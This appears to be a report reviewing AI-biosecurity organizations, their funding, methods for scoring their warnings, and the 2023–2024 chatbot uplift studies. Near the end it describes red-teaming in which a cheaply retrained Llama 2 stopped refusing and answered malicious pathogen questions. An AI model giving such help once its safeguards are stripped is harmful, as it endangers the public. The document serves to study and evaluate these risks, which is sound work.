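# The track record of AI-biosecurity organizations, 2022–2026

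## The organizations and the advice they gave

AI-biosecurity organizations study whether artificial intelligence could help people make biological weapons, and advise governments and AI companies on how to prevent it. The field is small and based mostly in the United States and Britain. Several of the organizations had worked for years on pandemics, laboratory accidents and germ warfare before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Since then, organizations in the field have issued warnings, run experiments, estimated the risk and proposed rules, and officials have acted on some of their advice.

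*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses "biosecurity" mainly to mean preventing the deliberate or unauthorized creation, acquisition or release of harmful biological agents. Accidents in legitimate research fall under the related field of biosafety.

### Who they are

Think tanks write for officials. RAND, a large American research corporation with long ties to the defense department, has a center on AI and security. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), in London, works on extreme risks of all kinds. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), in Washington, approaches the subject from defense policy, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) approaches it from technology policy. They mostly produce analysis and briefings, though RAND also ran one of the earliest controlled experiments.

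Biosecurity institutes grew out of public health and arms control. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, runs the AIxBio Global Forum as part of its biosecurity program. The forum commissions regular surveys of what AI can do in biology. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security does policy research and trains doctoral students for careers in the field.

Other organizations test AI models. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, began working with AI developers in February 2023, at first by red-teaming, in which its specialists asked the models questions an attacker might ask and judged the answers. Deloitte (2024) announced in April 2024 that it had bought substantially all of Gryphon's assets, and Gryphon, which gave some of the earliest warnings, no longer operates under its own name. SecureBio, a nonprofit, writes benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for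 comparing models with one another and with human experts, and assesses some models before their release. Active Site, a nonprofit formerly named Panoplia Laboratories, has people attempt laboratory work, some with AI and some without, and counts how many succeed.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks panels to estimate the probability of defined events. The panels include both subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts.

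The two official bodies that matter most here are the UK AI Security Institute and the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. The British government founded the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. The institute tests AI models itself. Congress created the commission to advise lawmakers, and it can propose laws but cannot pass them.

### From intent to harm

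To start an outbreak deliberately, someone has to plan the attack, acquire the organism and the equipment, produce enough of the agent in working condition, and release it so that it reaches people. Failure at any of these steps can end the attempt.

Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, told a US Senate forum that his team had asked the leading models of the day several dozen questions covering every step of developing a biological weapon. He reported that the models gave some accurate and useful information at every step but also made many mistakes. His team asked each question at least ten times because a model may answer correctly once and invent something the next time.

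Researchers know least about the last step, release. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a February 2026 survey of expert opinion by the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that most tests measure whether a model can guide someone through designing and producing a pathogen, and fewer cover logistics and release. Attackers have failed at this step before. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made a nerve agent but released it so badly on the Tokyo subway in 1995 that it killed 14 people when it might have killed hundreds. Nerve agents are chemical weapons, but the lesson also applies to biological ones.

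It is also unclear whether a lack of skill is the main obstacle for would-be attackers. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, as Transformer points out, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Many people have the training, but almost none of them want to use it for an attack. The worry is that AI could provide the training to some of the few people who do want to carry one out.

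How it could do so depends on the kind of AI. A large language model (LLM), the kind behind chatbots, learns mainly from text and answers in plain language. It can gather scattered information, explain it, suggest why an experiment failed, and help with the logistics of a plan. A biological design tool learns from biological data and predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other molecules. It affects what someone makes more than how they make it, and using it takes some training. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the public database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, and understood little of the results. An AI agent plans and carries out many steps by itself, using software or laboratory equipment, so it may let people use design tools they could not operate directly.

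All of this work is done on a computer, or *in silico*. Making a weapon also requires *wet-lab* work with physical materials, and much of the skill involved is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Chan and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that AI helps people mainly with the digital part.

AI and biosecurity meet at synthesis, when a digital sequence is made into a physical molecule. Laboratories commonly order DNA and RNA from commercial suppliers, and in synthesis screening those suppliers check what a customer orders and who the customer is. Many of the organizations favor screening because it applies at the same point whichever kind of AI, if any, the customer used.

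Uplift, the measure used throughout the debate, is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the internet alone. The comparison with the internet is needed because a model that recites a textbook adds little for someone who can find the textbook. If 5 in 100 people complete a task using the internet and 25 in 100 complete it using AI as well, the uplift is fivefold. A rise from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100 is also fivefold, but 95 in 100 still fail, so a multiple can mislead when it is given without the starting rate.

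It also matters who receives the help, because evidence about one group is poor evidence about the others. Novice uplift means help for people without laboratory training, and expert uplift means help for trained biologists. Chan and colleagues divide attackers further. A lone actor may gain information and still be unable to do the physical work. An organized group can pool its skills to use the same information, and a laboratory insider can get past checks that would stop an outsider. A state program is already capable and may gain little in relative terms, but a small improvement there could matter more than a large one for an amateur.

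### Warnings, forecasts and recommendations

These organizations produce three kinds of statement, often in the same document, and each fails in its own way.

Casagrande told the Senate forum that the models of 2023 probably made errors too often to support the planning of a complex scientific project, but that the next year's models would not have this shortcoming "unless prevented". He had some evidence for the trend. With the developers' help, his team had put more than a dozen questions, 10,000 times, to versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, and the older versions did significantly worse. Because his warning was conditional, anyone checking it has to establish whether the developers took steps to prevent the outcome before asking whether it occurred. Casagrande acknowledged that the main gap in the evidence was that no one had yet run a large enough experiment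 to measure how much the models helped.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. Respondents gave a median probability of 0.3 percent that human action, deliberate or accidental, would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median rose to 0.7 percent when they were asked to suppose that a future laboratory trial had found a fivefold uplift, from 5 percent success to 25 percent. The survey therefore specifies both the event being forecast and how much a given finding should change the estimate.

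Other forecasts are less precise. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, a paper for NTI's forum that draws on 21 expert interviews, Teran expects automated systems that design, test and refine proteins or genomes in a continuous loop to emerge within 6 to 18 months. The forecast has a deadline but gives no probability beyond the word "likely", and laboratories could disagree about whether a particular system qualifies.

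NTI has urged developers of biological design tools to adopt managed access, which limits the riskier tools to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Public records can show whether such recommendations were adopted, but not the level of danger. Adoption doesn't show that the advice was good, since a government can adopt poor advice or reject good advice.

The record should include reassurances as well as warnings. After running its own trial, Active Site wrote in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gave "some confidence there was not a large effect" as of mid-2025. Newer models can make this assessment outdated, as they can a warning.

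### Who pays, and who buys the tests

RAND reports in *How We're Funded* that its revenue for fiscal 2025 was $469.7 million, of which about 71 percent came from US federal agencies and less than 1 percent from private companies. Those proportions cover everything RAND studies, from schools to air bases, so they are a poor guide to how its AI work is funded. Donors support much of the research at its AI center, which RAND describes as largely "independently initiated". Donors to RAND as a whole include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long financed work on catastrophic risk, and a trust acting on the recommendation of Coefficient Giving.

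Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has funded work across the field. It recommended $14 million for RAND to spend at its president's discretion, and he assigned the money to biosecurity. It recommended £4 million over three years for CLTR and offered to match up to £3 million more from other donors. It was also to give $3.9 million to the doctoral program at Johns Hopkins. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a much smaller grant of $37,000 to measure how groups of experts perform on SecureBio's virology test.

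Open Philanthropy has funded people on different sides of the central dispute. It divided about $1.4 million among projects on the likelihood of biological threats, and the recipients included both Gryphon and Kathleen Vogel, a scholar known for stressing how much tacit knowledge weapons work demands. Still, a funder that worries about catastrophe may well prefer grantees who share that worry, and agreement among grantees of one foundation is weaker corroboration than agreement among people with no common funder.

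The testers have a more direct tie to AI companies, because their clients include the companies whose products they judge. Anthropic approached Gryphon Scientific, whose 2023 slides list its clients for this work as leading LLM developers and the governments of the US and another G7 country. According to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, its tests appear in model documentation or risk frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

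SecureBio has published its rules for such work. It asks some companies to cover its costs, takes nothing from others, and promises to disclose which. No payment may depend on the results. Companies see its reports before publication and may identify confidential business information for removal, but they cannot remove unfavorable findings. These are SecureBio's own promises, and outsiders can check only the parts that leave public evidence. One encouraging piece of evidence is that SecureBio published criticism of the safeguards on OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 even though OpenAI paid its costs for the 2026 assessment. At the time, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI's business, was considering a grant to SecureBio's separate outbreak-detection division. The foundation later awarded the grant of $17.2 million.

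Active Site's trial also had industry funding. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports the trial, lists three funders, which are the Frontier Model Forum, set up by leading AI companies; Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit concerned with pandemics; and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. It also acknowledges staff of six AI companies for help with design and operations. The trial found no significant benefit from AI on its main measure. The companies could welcome that result, so the trial's safeguards against bias are important. The researchers registered their plan in advance and fixed the statistical analysis before they knew which participants had used AI. The judges also didn't know this when they scored the work. One of the three judges came from SecureBio, which suggests how small the field is.

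Some industry-funded work has produced results that are uncomfortable for AI developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* records that the AI Safety Fund supported SecureBio's virology test, on which leading models later outscored expert virologists. Public bodies avoid industry funding, though the UK institute relies on developers' cooperation to examine a model before release.

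### Timeline, 2022–2026

- March 2022: Researchers report that a drug-discovery model can generate toxic molecules.
- June 2023: An MIT classroom exercise with chatbots raises the alarm about pandemic agents.
- October–December 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI; Britain founds its AI Safety Institute; Casagrande addresses the Senate forum.
- January 2024: OpenAI and RAND publish controlled tests.
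- April 2024: The White House issues a framework for synthesis screening.
- October 2024: Britain publishes screening guidance.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- April 2025: SecureBio releases the Virology Capabilities Test; the US biotechnology commission reports to Congress.
- May 2025: Trump signs an order on the safety of biological research; Anthropic applies its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards to a model for the first time.
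- July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, and the European Commission its code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- February 2026: Active Site publishes its laboratory trial; a bipartisan screening bill is before the US Senate.
- April 2026: SecureBio publishes its own assessment of GPT-5.5.

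## How to score a warning when no attack has occurred

Nobody had yet carried out an AI-enabled biological attack when Transformer surveyed expert opinion in February 2026. A few years without an attack are weak evidence about whether the organizations' warnings were correct, because serious attacks would be rare even if they were. Anyone scoring the warnings therefore needs other evidence, and needs to decide how to use it before looking at the results.

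### What four quiet years can show

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If one person thinks the true risk since 2022 has been 0.3 percent a year and another thinks it has been 1.5 percent, their estimates differ by a factor of five.

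If the risk is the same every year, the probability of four quiet years is the probability of one quiet year raised to the fourth power:

- at 0.3 percent a year, 0.997⁴ = 0.988
- at 1.5 percent a year, 0.985⁴ = 0.941

The chance of four years without an epidemic is about 98.8 percent if the annual risk is 0.3 percent, and about 94.1 percent if it is 1.5 percent. Dividing the first chance by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.05, so four quiet years should shift the odds toward the lower estimate by that factor. Someone who began with 50 percent on each estimate would end with 51 percent on the lower one. A common threshold for strong evidence is a ratio of 10 to 1, and reaching it would take ln 10 ÷ ln(0.997/0.985), or about 190 quiet years. A single epidemic would shift the odds by 5 to 1 toward the higher estimate, though investigators would still have to find out whether it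 began with an attack or an accident, and whether AI played a role.

Years without an attack count more heavily against warnings that gave a higher probability of one. About five years ahead, a US commission said it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. That implies a risk of at least 13 percent a year. Five years without such an attack would favor a forecast of 0.3 percent a year over the commission's by about 2 to 1. A critic at the Cato Institute objected instead that the commission's report, at more than 100 pages, gave no basis for its estimate beyond mentioning conversations with many experts.

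The Brier score, the standard method of scoring probabilities, runs into the same difficulty. It is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, whose 1950 paper, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, dealt with weather forecasts, which can be checked every day. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* defines the score as the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Over a run of years without an attack, the 0.3 percent forecaster scores 0.003², or 0.000009, and the 1.5 percent forecaster scores 0.015², or 0.000225.

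The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* converts Brier scores to an index on which 100 percent is perfect, and reports 70.6 percent for a group of superforecasters. Our two forecasters would get 99.7 and 98.5 percent simply because no attack occurred, and someone who put the risk at exactly zero would score higher than both. The less accurate forecaster can also stay ahead for decades. If the true risk were 1.5 percent a year, the forecaster who said 0.3 percent would have a 94 percent chance of being ahead after four years, and would more likely than not still be ahead after 45.

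### Evidence that can stand in for an attack

The Pentagon asked JASON, a panel of scientists that advises it, whether anyone could predict catastrophic terrorism. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009) concludes that nobody can validate a predictive model of an event that has not occurred, and that nobody should rely on an unvalidated model. But it points out that a rare event follows a chain of more likely ones, and it recommends working on "smaller, well-defined, testable pieces of the larger problem". Almost all the evidence about AI and biological weapons is about such pieces.

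Benchmark scores are the quickest evidence to collect, and testers can repeat the benchmarks on every new model. Low scores are more useful than high ones. One of the people who ran Active Site's laboratory trial explains in a post for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that companies could use benchmarks to help rule out danger as long as models did worse than experts. Once models did better than experts on most benchmarks, companies could no longer use them this way. But a high score doesn't establish that a novice can turn good answers into working biology, so it can't confirm the danger either.

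Human trials come closer because they measure uplift itself, but they take time. AI companies launched four new frontier models while Active Site's trial was running. The results depend on both the model's abilities and how well participants use it, so a trial may understate the help available to someone with more practice. It may also overstate the help, since organizers typically supply the materials and participants don't have to evade the police. According to the METR post, researchers do not yet know which error is larger. A result of "no significant difference" means only that the observed difference could not be distinguished from chance, and in a small trial the true effect could still be large.

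Expert forecasts can cover the whole path from a chatbot's answer to an epidemic, which no experiment can. But they are opinions, and events rarely show whether they were right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe extreme risks as a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies". Forecasts of nearer events can still be useful. Parry and colleagues asked people to predict the result of Active Site's trial and estimate the risk of an outbreak, then asked for the risk estimate again after the result was known. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The exercise scored the trial predictions within months and recorded how much the result changed each person's view of the larger danger.

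Near misses, such as foiled plots and failed attempts to obtain an agent, are the only substitute for attacks as evidence that involves real attackers. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) draws on a database of 581 terrorist attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Only 48 involved individuals seeking biological agents, and ten of those succeeded. The public record is also incomplete. It contains about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti they thought more than ten people a year intended to use the poison. Recorded plots could therefore rise just because the police disclosed more of them.

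Statisticians can try to estimate the frequency of large attacks from the frequency of small ones. *JASON Cautions on Predicting Terrorist Events* (Aftergood, 2009) says the JASON panel thought this approach might be useful. But *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) warns that estimates are least stable for the attacks that matter most, because big events are scarce, and that a badly chosen model can severely understate their probability. Past attacks also contain little information about AI.

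### Splitting an attack into stages

A stage model combines these kinds of evidence. Righetti, a researcher at the nonprofit GovAI, built one for a single scenario, in which up to five people acting for no state or organization make and release a virus that kills more than 10,000. He multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with the relevant education and enough money for the equipment. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory. O is the share of those who could also handle the practical side, including staying undetected. R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the probability that a release becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. Leaving out D gives the annual probability of an epidemic.

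Righetti estimates the first four quantities separately for three groups of people. He then changes some of them to represent a future AI that coaches users in both laboratory work and planning, before anyone adds safeguards. These are his central estimates for the quantities that change, along with the size of each group:

| | Biologists with a laboratory PhD | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
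|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus (L), now | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| The same, with AI coaching | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try in a year (R), now | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| The same, with AI coaching | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

He ran the model 100,000 times, drawing each quantity from a range. The median risk was 0.15 percent a year now (90 percent range: 0.02 to 1.4 percent) and 1.05 percent with AI coaching (0.15 to 12.75 percent). The two ranges overlap considerably.

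The number of people able to carry out the attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to try. He also assumes that people outside the PhD group become twice as willing to try once they know AI improves their chances, which no laboratory trial can test. If we multiply his central estimates with and without this assumption, we find that it accounts for nearly half of the increase in risk.

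A stage model is mainly useful for showing what a trial result would imply for the total risk and which assumption two people disagree about. It cannot make the total more reliable than its weakest parts. Righetti rates the available evidence as high for A and D, medium for O, and low for L, R and E. Trials could improve the estimate of L and, to some extent, O, but R and E would remain largely matters of judgment.

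Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters to review the model. Their median estimates were somewhat lower than his, at 0.1 percent now and 0.6 percent with AI coaching, though some individual ranges did not overlap. The similarity between the medians and his estimates is more interesting because the specialists included both Casagrande and Vogel, the scholar of tacit knowledge. But all the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's numbers, which may have pulled their answers toward his.

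### The scoring procedure

Scoring begins with a fixed rule for choosing claims. A claim qualifies if it is public, has a known date, can be checked against evidence, and comes from an organization with a biosecurity remit. Without this rule, the scorer will tend to pick famous claims, which often became famous because they were alarming or came true. If an institute makes 20 predictions and two come true by luck, someone who remembers only those two will think it has a perfect record. The rule has to include reassurances as well as warnings. It also helps to count the statements that were too vague to qualify, since an organization can avoid mistakes by never making a specific claim.

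The next step is to copy out the exact wording, including the conditions. "AI could help a terrorist" is true if such help is possible at all, so a period without attacks cannot refute it, and the scorer should not treat "could" as "will". Phrases about timing can be just as hard to test. OpenAI said more than once in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create biological threats, without giving a time frame.

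People who repeat a warning can easily drop its conditions. The 1.5 percent figure above applies only if AI reaches a stated level of skill, so a newspaper that reports it as the experts' forecast without that condition has changed the claim. Until a warning's condition is met, a scorer can check the condition but not the predicted consequence.

Then the scorer has to decide, before seeing the results, what would count for or against the claim. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set criteria in advance for a study in which non-experts planned attacks on paper. Any uplift had to be both statistically significant and large enough to matter. AI-assisted plans sometimes earned ratings equal to expert instruction, but the study confirmed a material gain over public tools only for radiological weapons.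 A scorer who chose the criterion afterward could have presented either finding as the main one.

Anyone scoring a 2023 claim now already knows what happened next. The best protection against hindsight bias is to use the test that the claim's author proposed at the time or, if there was none, the plainest reading of the original words. If the scorer had to choose the test after seeing the result, the confidence rating should be lower.

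The fourth step is to find the observable measure that most closely matches the claim in population, task, date and type of AI. A trial with novices tests a claim about novices better than a benchmark does, but neither is a good test of a claim about a state weapons program.

Before rating a warning, the scorer has to consider whether it prompted measures that prevented an attack, because counting attacks doesn't show whether the warning was a false alarm or the response succeeded. In the survey that produced the 0.3 percent figure, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required synthesis screening. At 0.4 percent, the probability of four years without an attack is 0.984, almost the same as the 0.988 probability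 if the danger had never arisen.

When no attack has occurred, two kinds of evidence can help score a warning that an attack would happen "unless prevented". One is a test of the models' ability to assist an attack, separate from the protections against it, such as a trial that uses models without their safeguards. The other is evidence that someone took the preventive step in time and that the step works. Without this second check, forecasters could excuse any failed prediction by claiming the attack was prevented. If nobody took the step, the warning should be scored like any other.

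The scorer then rates the claim and states their confidence in the rating. High confidence requires a measure closely related to the claim and agreement between independent sources. One good measure, or several indirect ones that agree, supports moderate confidence. Confidence is low if the evidence is only loosely related to the claim or comes only from an organization with an interest in the answer.

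### The rating scales

Predictions, including reassurances, receive one of five ratings:

- Held up: what the claim described happened by its deadline and under its conditions.
- Held up in part: a distinct part of the claim came true, or all of it did but late or for a different group of people.
- Did not hold up: the deadline passed, the conditions were met, and a measure capable of detecting the predicted result did not find it.
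- Not yet due: the deadline is still ahead, or the condition may still come true in time.
- Cannot be tested: the claim is too vague, its condition never came true, or no available measure could settle it.

A forecast that gives an event a very small probability will usually fall under "cannot be tested" even after its date has passed, unless it belongs to a set of forecasts large enough to score together.

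Recommendations have a separate scale:

- Adopted: the government or company did substantially what the advice asked, and the measure is in force.
- Adopted in part: the measure is narrower or weaker than the advice, or only some of those addressed took it up.
- Adopted then reversed: the measure took effect, and someone later withdrew it or let it lapse without an equivalent.
- Not adopted: those addressed have not acted on the advice.

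These ratings compare the advice with what happened. They don't measure influence, because officials may have planned a rule before an institute proposed it, or five organizations may have asked for the same thing. Adoption doesn't affect the prediction rating, since officials can act on a mistaken warning.

### An invented claim, scored

Imagine that in March 2024 a biosecurity institute publishes this warning: "Unless developers restrict access, chatbots released by the end of 2025 could enable a large share of people without laboratory training to produce a virus." The institute, the warning and the results below are invented.

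The claim qualifies because it is public and dated, comes from a body with the right remit, and describes something observable. It specifies a deadline, a group of people and a task. "Could enable" makes it a claim about ability, so the scorer does not need to find anyone who has done the task. The opening words make the claim conditional on what developers do. "A large share" needs a number, so the scorer uses a gain of at least ten percentage points over the internet alone, the gain Righetti uses for his AI laboratory coach. A trial will count against the claim if its margin of error rules out a gain that large.

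Several models released in 2025 outscore virologists on a benchmark. That fits the claim but doesn't test it, because answering questions is a different task from producing a virus. A trial with 600 novices came closer by having them try to produce a harmless virus. Of the 300 people with only the internet, 18 succeeded, compared with 27 of the 300 who also had AI models released in late 2025. The gain was three percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −1 to +7. Some developers had restricted access by then, but the trial used versions without restrictions, so those restrictions can't explain the result.

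Ten points lies outside that interval, so the claim did not hold up. Confidence in this rating is moderate because there is only one trial and the participants may have been poor at using the chatbots. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would have run from about −4 to +10, and the right rating would have been "cannot be tested".

A critic who had written that the same chatbots would give novices no help at all would not be vindicated either, because this trial cannot test that claim. Its results are compatible with a gain of seven percentage points, and even three could matter. In Righetti's model, only 1 percent of science and engineering graduates can make a virus now, so a three-point gain in that group would quadruple the number who could.

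If the institute had also advised all five leading developers to restrict access, and two had done so, its recommendation would count as partly adopted, but the rating of its prediction would not change.

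## The chatbot warnings of 2023 and the first controlled tests

In 2023 researchers from MIT and SecureBio ran two exercises in which people asked chatbots for help with a biological attack. Neither exercise had a comparison group that used only the internet. RAND and OpenAI published the first tests with such a group in January 2024. The four studies used models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Developers have replaced those models several times since, so the studies can help settle claims about the chatbots of 2023 but not about those of 2026.

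### Two demonstrations

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the first exercise, held in an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking GPT-4, Bard and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four viruses and gave guidance on obtaining them, though they missed a serious obstacle to making one of the four.

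Soice and colleagues conclude that LLMs will put agents capable of causing a pandemic within reach of many people, including those with little laboratory experience, "as soon as they [the agents] are credibly identified". The condition matters because they thought none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic, given existing immunity, weak transmission or, for smallpox, the difficulty of making it. They also wrote that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert to cause a pandemic. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a critique by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), quotes the sentence but replaces the condition with an ellipsis, so the warning reads as a forecast about any pathogen.

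The evidence behind the warning was thin, as Soice and colleagues acknowledged. They called the work "a qualitative classroom exercise" and based the paper on what each group reported at the end of the hour, without detailed records. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, so the results don't show how much they learned from the chatbots and how much they would have found anyway.

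The second exercise dealt with open models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run and retrain it. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models...* (2023), a paper on whether such releases would let many people obtain pandemic agents, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants had one to three hours to find out how to obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. The researchers chose this virus because they expected present-day immunity to stop it from spreading.

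The researchers told participants to put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2, Meta's own and one that outsiders had retrained to stop refusing. Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instruction closely. Meta's version almost always refused these questions, while the retrained version nearly always tried to answer them. The retraining cost about $200, compared with an estimated $5 million for the computing needed to train the original. Nobody obtained enough information to get the virus, although one participant came very close. False answers, including invented references, wasted a lot of the participants' time.

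Gopal and colleagues then asked the retrained model for the pieces that participants had missed, and it supplied each one. But they had already written a checklist of the correct answers, so unlike a novice, they knew what to ask and could recognize a mistake. Their test shows that the information was in the model, and is much weaker evidence that a novice could get it out.

The exercise did show that a cheap change can remove an open model's safeguards. It could not measure how much a model helps beyond what the internet already offers, because it compared two versions of a model, let all 17 participants search the web, and had no group that used only the internet. Gopal and colleagues expected critics to point out that the same information was already online or in print, and answered that LLMs make it quicker to find and easier to understand, and that people are more likely to attempt something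 that looks feasible. This reasonably answers the claim that public information can't add to the danger. It also makes the lack of an internet-only group a bigger problem, since that group would have shown how much time and effort the model saved.

The paper is more cautious about the models of the time than its title suggests. Gopal and colleagues wrote that current models "arguably have not yet crossed the threshold" at which unrestricted access does more harm than good, but that "future models will."

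### RAND's interim and final reports

RAND ran the first published comparison of LLMs with the internet, and reported on it twice. The interim report came out on October 16, 2023. According to Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, which reproduces part of RAND's page for that report, the preliminary findings were that the models had given no explicit instructions for making a weapon but had offered guidance that could help someone plan an attack. RAND told its newsletter readers that LLMs could produce "concerning outputs", and that it was not yet known whether these added anything to what was already online.

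Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the interim report oversimplified what it takes to make a biological weapon, according to DailyAI. He wrote that a chatbot might save someone a little time over a search engine, but questioned whether that person would know how to do the laboratory work. Meta had released Llama 2 and had an interest in the answer, but his point was fair because RAND was studying only the planning of an attack.

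RAND's final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), came out in January 2024. It lists the MIT exercise and Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, among the concerns that prompted the work. The researchers formed 12 teams of three and gave each team one of four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second also had a chatbot that the report calls LLM A, and a third had LLM B. The teams had seven weeks to write an attack plan, with a limit of 80 hours per person. The participants were not novices, as RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew LLMs.

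Four experts in biology and four in security judged the plans on a nine-point scale, on which 1 to 3 meant untenable, 4 to 6 problematic and 7 to 9 satisfactory. Each plan received one score for its biology and another for its operations, meaning the practical side of the attack. To get an overall viability score, RAND multiplied the two and took the square root. A plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while a plan with two scores of 3 gets 3, so strength in one area can't make up for failure in the other. The average scores were:

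| | Internet only | LLM A and internet | LLM B and internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 |
| Operations | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 |
| Overall viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |
| Difference in viability from internet only | – | +0.12 (p = 0.87) | −0.56 (p = 0.25) |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the chatbot had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. The p-values for both chatbots were well above 0.05. With the two combined, the teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower than the teams without one (p = 0.64), and none of the plans was satisfactory.

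RAND also formed three extra teams. Two consisted of people with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. These teams were the closest the study had to novices, but both had a chatbot and no similar team worked with only the internet, so their scores can't be used to measure novice uplift. The third extra team knew LLMs very well and achieved the highest score, 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attributed this mainly to careful reading of the scientific literature. Only four experts judged that plan, and it did not go through the group discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

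### What the RAND result could rule out

With so few teams, chance had a large influence on the averages. The scores of the four internet-only plans ranged from 2.99 to 4.32. The 95 percent confidence interval we calculated from the published scores runs from about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of having either LLM, and from about −1.8 to +2.0 for LLM A alone. The test could easily have missed a chatbot that raised the quality of a plan by half a point.

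Mouton and colleagues acknowledged this, estimating that their study could detect a change of about one point and that detecting a change of 0.22 points would take a sample ten times as large. Ten times may be too low, because halving the difference a study can detect usually takes four times the sample. By that rule, the study would have needed about 20 times as many teams, or more than 700 people.

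The result does show, however, that the chatbots in the study didn't turn poor plans into good ones, which is a more useful finding than "no significant difference". The internet-only plans averaged 3.5, and a satisfactory plan needed at least 7. Even the top of the wider interval would raise the average only to about 5.5, which is still in the problematic range.

RAND's null result applies to chatbots with their safeguards in place. LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, and the teams using it went back to search engines. LLM B answered more freely, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. RAND did not test retrained models or models without safeguards, so its result doesn't contradict Gopal and colleagues, who warned about those models. A null result can mean that a model lacks the information to help, or that it has the information but refuses to provide it. The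 refusals suggest that the second explanation accounts for part of LLM A's score.

### OpenAI's study and the disputed correction

A week after RAND's newsletter announced the final report, OpenAI published a larger test. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and lab experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The biologists given GPT-4 received a research version that answered dangerous questions directly instead of refusing, and the students received the ordinary version.

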